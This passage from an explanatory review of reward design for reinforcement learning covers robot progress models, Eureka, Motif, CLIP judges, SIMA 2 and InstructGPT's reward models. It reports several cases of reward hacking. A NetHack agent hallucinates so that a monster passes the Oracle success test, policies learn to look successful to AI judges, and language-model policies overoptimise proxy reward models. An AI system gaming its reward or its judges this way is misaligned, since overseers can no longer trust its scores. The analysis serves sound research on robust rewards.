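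Mistakes are rare even in this collection, taking up 0.08% of the labelled frames in the parcel task and 3.1% in the bottle task. Every episode also ends in success, so a model can learn from them to recognize recovery but not an attempt that will fail.

### Accurate scores and useful rewards

Most of these results measure accuracy on stored videos. There is now evidence for two warnings in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), that an accurate progress model may be unsuitable for controlling a robot and that a reward may improve a policy without tracking progress accurately.

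In Lee and colleagues' simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy correlated closely (0.83) with the success of the policies trained with it. But they compared versions of one model, most of them fine-tuned on those same tasks. When Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward as the reward on four other simulated tasks, the policies hardly ever succeeded, even though they had started from demonstrations. RoboReward was trained on videos of real robots, so the simulated scenes may have been too different from its training data.

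*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that trained simulated robots from scratch on 75 tasks. The table shows average success rates.

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |
| RoboStep | 49.0% |
| SOLE-R1 | 11.8% |
| True success only | 8.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |

RoboStep, the researchers' own method, leads partly because it has better information. It divides a task into steps and rewards each with code that reads the simulator's data, using a vision-language model only to check whether a step is complete. The other models used only pictures. Still, three of the four did no better than a sparse reward for true success. TOPReward had ordered frames better than Robometer, but here the two did equally poorly.

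At each step, SOLE-R1 (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) writes a short explanation of what has changed, then gives a progress score. Its training videos include reversed segments and simulated robots making random movements in the middle of a task. In the researchers' own experiments, robots that started from random behaviour, with SOLE-R1's scores as their only reward, learned 24 of 40 new tasks, compared with fewer than 10 with the other models. Policies trained on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro soon learned to look successful without completing the task. SOLE-R1 did better than the other progress models in both experiments, but how well it worked differed between them.

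In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show the opposite case, a useful reward with poor accuracy. They trained a model to place a frame on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 1, using elapsed time for the labels. Its average error was 0.30. If the test frames were spread evenly over the scale, as the training frames were, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27. Yet the reward improved simulated policies that had already learned from demonstrations, and it helped with copying demonstrations on four real tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' test, where robots started from scratch, it reached only 6.5%.

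Average error can overstate or understate how much a reward model's mistakes will harm RL. If a model scores every attempt 0.3 too high, its error is large, but a robot that gets one score per attempt can still tell its better attempts from its worse ones. But if a model using RoboReward's scale correctly scores 99 kinds of failure as 1 and wrongly scores one more as 5, its average error on those hundred failures is only 0.04, yet RL may train the robot to fail in the one way that earns a 5.

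## Eureka: a language model that writes reward code

RoboReward runs a model with billions of parameters every time it scores an attempt. A language model can instead write the reward as code before training starts, so each score takes only a few lines of arithmetic. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 this way and automated the trial and error that most human designers rely on.

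Earlier methods left less of the reward design to the language model. In Language to Rewards, people wrote a set of reward terms in advance, and the model only chose among them and set their values. It handled 90% of its test tasks, compared with 50% for the method it replaced, according to the *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In Eureka, GPT-4 also selects which quantities the reward uses and how to combine them.

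### Writing, training and revising

Eureka needs a short description of the task, the part of the simulator's code that defines what the program can measure (such as positions and speeds), and a success measure. It then repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. The simulator trains an agent on each function that runs without errors.
3. The program applies the success measure to each agent and picks the function whose agent did best.
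4. The program writes out how each term of that function, and the success measure, changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads this record and writes 16 new versions of the function.

Each search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. In total, they tried up to 400 reward functions for each task and trained a new agent for nearly every one.

GPT-4 receives the training record with advice on how to read it. For example, if a term hardly changes during training, the agent isn't learning to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. When a humanoid robot was trained to run fast, the posture term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 while the speed term rose from about 1 to over 200. The speed term was exp(v), which is 148 at a speed v of 5. GPT-4 changed it to exp(v/5), which is 2.7 at that speed, and also rescaled the posture term and added a cost for effort. The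 robot's score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the success measure, without the record of the separate terms, the average score over nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

### A revision with a mistake in it

In another task, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, then to another, and so on. The success measure counts how many targets it reaches in a row. In simplified notation, one of GPT-4's reward functions was

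```python
mismatch = abs(dot(object_rot, target_rot) - 1) / 2
reward = exp(-20 * mismatch)
```

The mismatch is 0 when the four numbers that describe the object's orientation equal those of the target. A mismatch of 0.01 earns 0.82, and a mismatch of 0.1 earns 0.14. An agent trained on this function reached 9.29 targets in a row. GPT-4 then kept the orientation term and added a penalty, which it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

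```python
penalty = exp(-10 * (spin - 5)) if spin > 5 else 0
reward = exp(-20 * mismatch) - penalty
```

The score rose to 10.43, but the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, when it should grow. At a spin of 5.1 the agent loses 0.37, and at a spin of 6 it loses only 0.00005. The higher score may have been luck, since Ma and colleagues trained only one agent per function during the search.

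*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes evidence that reward code runs from evidence that the reward rises and falls with real progress on the task. The spin penalty runs despite its mistake. Eureka's search would reject such a mistake only if it lowered the success measure, but a person can find it by reading two lines.

### How Eureka compared with experts

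Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, including a four-legged robot, a drone and several robot hands. Each task came with a reward function written by the researchers who had designed the task. The paper reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed the researchers' rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

The 83% is 24 of the 29 tasks, including tasks where Eureka only matched the experts. The 52% is measured on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the success measure alone and 1 is the result of training with the expert's reward. Ma and colleagues capped each task's score at 3 before averaging because a few were extreme. One reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. That reward was negatively correlated with the expert's (−0.30), so GPT-4 hadn't simply reproduced a familiar formula.

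The experts had an advantage in the comparison because the settings of the RL algorithm had been tuned to suit their rewards. Eureka had one too, because its search could choose the best of hundreds of functions using the same measure that decided the final comparison. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each winning function, so the result doesn't rest on one lucky training run. But according to the review, comparing only the final agents hides how much computation the search needed. A single search took up to a day on eight A100 graphics processors.

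Eureka's best-known result is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. GPT-4 first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and an agent trained on it. The agent then practised with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin, and learned to complete many spins in a row. Agents trained in only one of the two stages couldn't complete a single spin. Ma and colleagues, rather than GPT-4, chose the stages and the sequence.

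### Someone has to measure success first

All 29 tasks came with a success measure in code, such as how far the cabinet door has opened or how far the robot has run. Without one, the program can't tell which of its 16 reward functions is best. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka requires a measure that people can easily define. Eureka can therefore give an agent more guidance towards a goal, but only if someone can state and measure that goal.

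Any faults in the success measure also carry over to the rewards that the search finds. In one task, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the measure checks only whether the kettle's spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket, so an agent could succeed without tilting the kettle. Starting from the expert's reward, Eureka raised the success rate on this measure from 11% to 91% in one round of revision.

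GPT-4 could probably write 16 reward functions for the haunted house, but the program would have no way to choose between the 16 resulting houses. A person could choose, but would need at least 15 comparisons to find the best one. Judges in the Minecraft contest needed 5.4 minutes per comparison, so 15 comparisons would take 81 minutes per round, or nearly seven hours for a five-round search.

Ma and colleagues tried a less laborious way to use human judgement. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round for the running humanoid, and a person watched the result and commented in plain English. With the first function, the humanoid moved forward in squat jumps. After a comment, the second made it alternate its legs, but it kept its body low, like a duck. With the third, it hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added a penalty for using the legs unequally but dropped its earlier penalty for a low body,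 and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

Twenty students who weren't involved in the research compared the final robot with the one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, even though it ran a little slower. The success measure was speed, which missed part of what people wanted. The comparison covered only one task, and each round produced only one reward function, with no alternatives to choose from, so the method depended on GPT-4 interpreting each comment correctly.

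Text2Reward also uses people's opinions. It shows them the trained agent and revises the reward code in response to their comments. REvolve uses people's evaluations of the agents' behaviour to guide a search over many reward functions. This lets people express wishes such as "less aggressive", but the result depends on how consistent they are.

### Reward Design Agent: a model that watches the results

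Eureka's training record contains only numbers, and quite different behaviour can produce similar numbers. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a humanoid that has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal without losing contact. Agents trained with Eureka's rewards got the package to the goal 95% of the time, but by kicking or throwing it.

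The Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses GPT-5, which can interpret images, to divide the instruction into subtasks and write four or eight reward functions. After an agent has been trained with each function, GPT-5 looks at images from three of each agent's attempts, together with the reward values. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why. RDA selects the function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

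In one round of the package task, GPT-5 noted that the robot was leaning on the box with its body instead of using both hands. The code had rewarded the average of the two hands' contact scores. GPT-5 changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two scores. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, the average is still 0.4, but the smaller score is 0, so the robot earns nothing for moving the box.

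The table shows average results on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. Each benchmark's own code measures success. For alignment, another model, GPT-4.1, rates from 0 to 1 how well videos of the agent match the instruction.

| | RDA | Eureka | Expert-written | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop: alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Tabletop: success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
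| Humanoid: alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Humanoid: success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Eureka also used GPT-5, with the same instructions and computing budget. Most of the difference came from using the videos, which raised average alignment on two of the tasks from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing the tasks into subtasks then raised it only to 0.84.

The alignment ratings call for some caution because the paper reports no check of them against human judgement. In the basketball task, where the humanoid must get a ball into the basket, RDA's agents received a perfect 1.00 for alignment, apparently from GPT-4.1, but had a success rate of zero. Lee and colleagues found that the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the agents from exploring throws. Excluding basketball, RDA still leads Eureka on the humanoid tasks, by 0.60 to 0.46. No method succeeded at the door task, and Eureka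 did better than RDA at inserting a peg (99% success against 67%).

RDA doesn't remove the need for a success measure either. A model chooses the best reward function, but GPT-5 also receives the coded success condition and instructions to include a large bonus for meeting it. For a task without such a condition, RDA would have to rely entirely on the model's judgment.

Using the model only to choose between trained agents prevents an agent from adjusting its behaviour during training to get a higher rating. Picking the highest of 40 ratings still favours agents that the model has overrated. Even so, generating eight functions per round instead of one raised success from 20% to 100% on the two tasks mentioned above. More candidates require more training, and a full search for one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 GPU-hours.

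### CoRe: code plus a learned correction

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) objects that training an agent for every candidate is impractical outside a simulator. Some later methods save time by giving weak candidates less training or by reusing old experience. Others test reward code on recorded behaviour. Given two clips, a good reward function should give the higher total to the one a judge prefers. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) uses this test to evaluate code without further RL training. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) has a language model write the form of the reward and then fits its numerical values to rankings.

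*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses the test to avoid a problem with choosing reward functions by task completion. In a task where a robot arm hammers in a nail, choosing this way favours functions that heavily weight the nail's movement, and the robot may learn to hit the nail with the hammer's handle. CoRe instead has Gemini 2.0 Flash compare pairs of videos, and keeps the function that agrees with the most comparisons. A function that gives the preferred video a higher total reward in 80 of 100 pairs scores 0.8.

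Code can use only the quantities that the program measures, and these may describe a hammer well but a crumpled cloth poorly. CoRe therefore adds a second reward from a neural network that scores images. The network learns from the same comparisons, much as in Christiano and colleagues' method. Gemini also estimates how complete the task is in each frame, and training pushes the network's rewards to follow a similar pattern. The full reward is

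reward = coded part + learned part

with each part limited to between −0.5 and 0.5.

The table shows average success on seven simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's dense reward | 99.3% |
| CoRe | 99.0% |
| CoRe's coded part alone | 83.4% |
| Eureka | 75.5% |
| Text2Reward | 74.2% |
| Success only | 69.6% |
| CoRe's learned part alone | 59.0% |

The two parts complement each other. On a button-pressing task, agents succeeded 59.3% of the time with the coded part alone, 8.7% with the learned part alone, and every time with both. The learned part did better than the coded part on three tasks with cloth, rope and water. A full CoRe run took about two hours and cost $0.37 in model fees.

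The comparison probably understates Eureka's ability, because Ni and colleagues allowed it 20 candidates per task from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, whereas the original experiment allowed up to 400 from GPT-4. CoRe's 98% score on the hammer task doesn't prove that the robot used the hammer's head, since the benchmark also counts a blow with the handle as a success. On a real robot arm, the policy trained with CoRe succeeded at hammering in 16 of 20 attempts, and the one trained with Eureka in none.

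Ni and colleagues also trained CoRe's learned part on images that a real camera couldn't take, with the robot arm made invisible and the camera pointed at the objects. This makes changes to the objects easier to see, but the network can't learn to penalize the way the arm moves.

Gemini's comparisons were far from reliable. It chose the video with more of the task completed in 51.5% of pairs, chose the wrong one in 15.0%, and chose neither in the rest. When it did choose, it was right about 77% of the time. Ni and colleagues could calculate these figures because they could measure task completion in their simulated tasks. For a haunted house, they could only have checked Gemini's choices against people's opinions.

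## General AI models as judges in open-ended games

The Reward Design Agent and CoRe used general AI models to judge agents, but code still supplied much of the reward. A simpler approach is to ask a pretrained model whether the agent is doing what someone requested and use the answer as the reward. This avoids writing a formula or, as Lee and colleagues did for RoboReward, collecting scored attempts to train a specialised reward model. Open-ended games suit this approach because they allow many goals that have no success test, and a model trained on web text already contains some information about what progress in a popular game looks like.

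### A language model that compares NetHack messages

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to judge events in the dungeon game NetHack. Llama 2 can't process pictures, but about 10% to 20% of NetHack's screens include a short text message, such as "The door opens." The method has three steps:

1. Llama 2 compares 500,000 pairs of messages from games that other agents played. For each pair, it picks the message that suggests better play, or neither.
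2. A small network learns to predict these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for human choices.
3. A new agent plays the game and receives the network's output as its reward.

The second step trains a reward model, but only to reproduce Llama 2's judgements quickly. The agent trains at about 20,000 frames per second, far too fast for a model with 70 billion parameters to judge each frame.

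If the network gives a message the value R, the agent's reward is

r = R / N³

where N is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the episode. Values below the median count as zero. A message worth 2 therefore earns 2 the first time, 0.25 the second time and 0.07 the third. When the researchers removed this division, agents fell into endless loops, because Llama 2 favoured using armour and weapons and the game's controls in that task didn't allow it. Like the cow formula, Motif needed a hand-written rule against collecting the same reward repeatedly.

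Agents trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. Motif's reward also discouraged some behaviour that a human player would find odd. Agents trained on the score killed their own pet 99.4% of the time, because this earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill. With Motif's reward, agents did so 33.4% of the time, though the rate varied widely between runs. In tasks that reward an agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents without Motif's reward never succeeded, even with a bonus for novelty, but agents with it made significant progress.

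Llama 2's reasoning was not always sound. In one example from Klissarov and colleagues, it preferred a message about "a staircase up" to one about solid stone because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although a staircase up leads the other way. Larger versions of Llama 2 did give better rewards, with success at reaching the third level rising as the model grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters.

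### Finding the Oracle by hallucinating

The hardest task rewards the agent for finding the Oracle, a character more than five levels down. Agents trained on both this reward and Motif's succeeded about 30% of the time. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. But Klissarov and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour and found that they almost never went past the first level.

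An agent playing NetHack survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, so the agent stayed close to a monster without attacking until it looked like the Oracle. The task's success test checks whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle, so the task counted as complete.

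The environment's hand-written success test was at fault, because it accepted a monster as the Oracle. Llama 2 had finished its comparisons before the agent started training, and it never judged whether the agent had completed this task.

Motif's reward still contributed. Agents trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle didn't discover the trick, presumably because they never learned to survive long enough. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards together produce bad behaviour that neither produces alone. The Oracle reward seemed harmless on its own partly because agents trained on it learned nothing useful.

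The researchers then changed the test to count finding the Oracle only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents with both rewards still found the real Oracle, but less often than the original 30%.

### Early tests with CLIP

Two papers from late 2023 used CLIP, the image-text model that Fan and colleagues built MineCLIP from, without training it on the tasks. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP in a simulated home, where an agent had to find, lift and move objects, and on a simulated Android phone, where it had to open apps. They computed the probability of the goal compared with a list of other goals, much as MineCLIP does, but gave a reward of 1 if that probability was above a threshold and 0 if it was below.

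The true reward rose along with CLIP's, although the agents never received the true reward during training. The true reward stayed somewhat lower, but Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Longer training might have given the agents more opportunity to find mistakes in CLIP's reward. Increasing CLIP's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made its rewards more accurate and the agents more successful.

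Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated humanoid a single sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and rewarded it for how well the camera picture matched. One of the researchers judged the results and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, standing, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It managed hands on hips in 64% of attempts, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. (Its round feet may make the last of these impossible.)

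The robot never learned to kneel with any of the three smaller CLIP models, but succeeded every time with the largest, although the rewards had agreed more closely with human labels at each increase in model size.

Success also depended on how the simulated scene looked. With the simulator's original colours, even the largest model produced only 36% success at kneeling. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position then raised it to 100%. This fits Fan and colleagues' explanation of why untuned CLIP failed in Minecraft.

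### SIMA 2: Gemini sets the tasks and scores the attempts

A single image can show whether a robot is kneeling, but judging whether a player put out a campfire or found it already out requires video. By 2025, general AI models could judge whole videos. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used Gemini, Google's general AI model, to invent tasks for a game-playing agent and score its attempts.

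The agent, SIMA 2, is itself a version of Gemini. It receives the screen image and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team first trained it on recordings of people playing several games, then with RL on tasks where code could check for success. They then let it practise without further human demonstrations in ASKA, a Viking survival game it hadn't trained on.

One Gemini model proposes a task that the agent could probably achieve from its current position. The agent tries it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, using a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The researchers wrote the rubric by adjusting the prompt until the scores matched people's choices between pairs of attempts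 in a small dataset.

The first experiment used a fixed set of tasks, such as picking up sticks, opening a menu and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed them all and scored higher on average than people with at least several hours' experience of the game.

In the second experiment, Gemini chose the tasks and focused on the agent's weaker skills, such as using ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. The SIMA Team then tested the agent by giving it instructions for working through the game's early stages. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

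SIMA 2 also practised in cities generated by Genie 3, a model that creates a playable world from a description. It improved on nearly all its training tasks there, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised.

Most of these gains are in Gemini's score, which was also the training signal, so they have the same weakness as MineCLIP's results on creative tasks. The shelter is stronger evidence because building one is a definite event in the game. The SIMA Team also compared SIMA 2 with its predecessor on coded tests for ASKA, mostly based on on-screen text, but they don't report how the agent did on those tests after practising.

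They also don't disclose how often Gemini's scores agreed with people's judgements, how many failed attempts it passed, the rubric's wording, the number of human comparisons behind the rubric, or exactly how the scores affect training. The agreement rate matters because a prompt adjusted on a small set of examples can do much worse on others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI judge of software projects that agreed with people on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune its prompt, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. That implies about 41% agreement on the other 39. These figures don't predict Gemini's accuracy, because judging videos of a game is a different task, but they show why a test on fresh examples is necessary.

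### Why false positives do more harm than missed successes

An agent in training produces more of whatever the judge rewards, so the two kinds of mistake have different effects. Suppose the task is to put out a campfire. A beginner agent that tries succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise leaves the fire burning in full view. It could also turn the camera away from the fire, which it can do every time.

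The table compares two invented judges whose approvals each earn a reward of 1. The strict judge misses many real successes, while the lenient one approves every real success but sometimes counts a fire as out because it isn't visible.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Approves when the fire is out | 60% | 100% |
| Approves when the camera has turned away | 0% | 30% |
| Average reward for a beginner who tries | 0.06 | 0.10 |
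| Average reward for turning away | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average reward for an expert who succeeds 90% of the time | 0.54 | 0.90 |

With the strict judge, only trying to put out the fire earns any reward, so the agent learns the task, though slowly. With the lenient judge, a beginner earns three times as much by turning away as by trying, so training moves it towards turning away. Putting out the fire would eventually earn more, but the agent stops practising before it gets good enough to do so.

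The lenient judge would look better in an ordinary accuracy test. On 50 videos of extinguished fires and 50 of an agent turning away, it would make 15 mistakes and the strict judge would make 20.

Missed successes can also prevent learning if they are systematic. A judge that rejected every extinguished fire would give the agent nothing to learn from, and one that rejected a particular method would discourage the agent from using it. The strict judge does little harm here because it still approves most successes, whichever method the agent uses.

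Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared the effects of false positives and missed successes in three environments, including Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. False positives reduced the agents' final scores more. The researchers also found that agents guided by vision-language models often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring.

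Huang and colleagues argue that this happens because a false positive overstates how close the agent is to its goal. For example, an agent that has to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may receive a high reward for just picking up the tool, and would later have to go back and do the repair. They also prove that false positives can weaken a mathematical guarantee on how far the agent's final performance falls short of the best possible, while missed successes don't affect the guarantee. The experiments are more direct evidence, because a weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a worse agent.

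Many of the false positives came from measuring the similarity between a video and a sentence. The models still gave high scores when the researchers reversed a video, put "do not" in front of the instruction or swapped the order of two tasks. These were relatively small CLIP-type models. A newer model that can reason about a video in words may handle such cases better.

Designers can make a judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026), a robotics project, found that a vision-language model answered "yes" too readily when asked whether an attempt had succeeded. The project counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. ZeroGUI, a method for training agents to operate computer programs, queries the judge several times and requires a unanimous answer, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning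 in GUI Agents* (2026).

If the lenient judge's mistakes were independent, requiring three approvals would cut its false positive rate from 30% to 2.7% (0.3³). But a video that misleads a model once will probably mislead it again, so the real improvement would be smaller. The survey describes keeping judges reliable under sustained training as an open problem.

### A prompt is also a specification

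Another remedy is to write a more careful prompt. Gumbsch and colleagues, who developed Demo2Reward, note that earlier projects gave their models the rules of the game, many worked examples or explanations of the pictures on the screen. They object that this "reintroduces the original reward-specification bottleneck", because someone again has to understand the task in detail and write down what to reward. Demo2Reward rewrites the prompt automatically but still needs demonstrations that a person has marked.

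Even small wording choices affect the reward. Baumli and colleagues found that, in their phone tasks, describing the finished screen ("Screenshot of [app] on Android") worked better than giving the command ("Open [app]"). They suggest this is because CLIP learned from image captions, which describe what is in a picture.

As with a hand-written reward, the designer of a Motif prompt decides which behaviour to favour. The standard prompt tells Llama 2 to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. Agents played fairly well without this hint, but scored clearly higher with it. Klissarov and colleagues also tried three more specific prompts, each naming one aim and ruling out others. Compared with the prompt without a hint, agents collected 106% more gold when the prompt favoured gold, killed 150% more monsters when it favoured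 combat and descended 17% more when it favoured going down.

As a side effect of the combat prompt, the message for confirming an attack on the pet dog was also among those that rose most in the reward's ranking. The prompt specified combat and gave killing monsters only as an example, so it didn't exclude attacking the pet. A hand-written reward for every hit would have the same flaw.

Prompts are easier to write than reward code, but their effects can be harder to predict. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the standard prompt without changing its meaning much, then trained agents on the Oracle task again. These agents went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle instead of eating the yellow mold. Neither prompt mentioned the Oracle or hallucination, so a designer could hardly have predicted this difference from the wording. Rewording made no significant difference when the aim was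 a high game score, perhaps because many kinds of play can lead to a high score.

Rocamonde and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for complicated tasks, because a single sentence may not contain enough information about what the person wants. They suggest that a model could discuss the task with the user first, and they recommend independent monitoring of agents trained this way. For the village house, a designer could give the judge the contest organisers' full instructions. Those instructions don't mention walling in a villager, but a general model might still classify it as harmful, as a person would. The designer would need to test this by showing the judge videos of such cases and comparing its judgments with people's.

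## Written answers: from rater preferences to rubrics

Much of what people ask a language model to write has no test for success either. A story about a bear that makes friends with a seal can be good in many ways. Even when the answer to a medical question includes a single safe dose, the model still has to choose what to explain, what to warn about and how much to say. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering, which a program can grade more easily.

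### InstructGPT: a reward model for text

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method behind the backflip to written answers. They started from GPT-3, a language model that continues text but often ignores instructions, and turned it into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The model learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
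3. The model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, and RL adjusted it to earn more of the predicted reward.

A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts produced between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These carry less information than the same number of separate judgements, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. The reward model gave each whole answer one score and learned from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula.

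Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT beat two GPT-3 models trained on public collections of easily graded tasks 78% and 79% of the time.

The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. A reward model could hardly do much better when the contractors disagree this often. The contractors also hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

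### What raters cost in 2026

Mercor, which recruits people to train AI systems, puts average US pay for this work at $31 an hour in early 2026, with the top tenth earning over $100 (*AI Trainer Salary*). Specialists cost more. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor advertises an average of $86 an hour, pays its experts about $2 million a day and hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. At that average, the daily total would buy about 23,000 hours of work.

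According to Sacra, an investment research firm, contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor's customers spend, so an hour of work paid at $86 costs a developer roughly $123 to $143.

Nobody has published how long InstructGPT's rankings took. If each of the 33,000 rankings took ten minutes, the total would be 5,500 hours. Wages for that time would be about $170,000 today at the average rate and $470,000 at the expert rate.

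### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A policy can learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly. To measure how quickly this happens, researchers would need people to judge answers repeatedly throughout training. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. They then trained a policy on a proxy's reward while scoring its answers with the gold model.

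At first both scores rose. Later the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. It is the average, over the answers the trained policy now writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. A KL divergence of 2.3 means that a typical answer is about 10 times as likely as before. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under RL closely followed

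R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are numbers fitted to each experiment. The starting policy has a score of 0. The table works through one curve with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| d | KL divergence | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.78 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.74 |

The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is about 4.5 here. By d = 16 the policy is worse than before training, although its proxy reward is higher than ever. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. If β were 0.3, the peak would rise to 3.1 and move to d = 10.3, so a better reward model allows more training and better answers.

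Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift, which also caused the endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Fresh labels should again remedy this. If we assume for simplicity that α and β stay the same, dividing the training into k rounds with a new proxy for each adds βd ln k to the final score. At d = 8 in the example, using two rounds instead of one would raise the score from 1.35 to 3.56. Each doubling of the rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, but a later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also describes diminishing gains from retraining on new human feedback.

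InstructGPT's training subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy moved away from its starting point. In the gold-model experiments, such a penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It didn't produce better answers at any given distance from the starting point, although this result may depend on the training settings.

The gold model's scores were not always accurate. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a program generated many answers and submitted the one that the proxy rated highest. With 10 answers, it submitted "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it submitted a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000, it submitted a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

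### What newer experiments add

Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons at a KL divergence of K. Roughly, the gain grows with

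√min(ln M, K)

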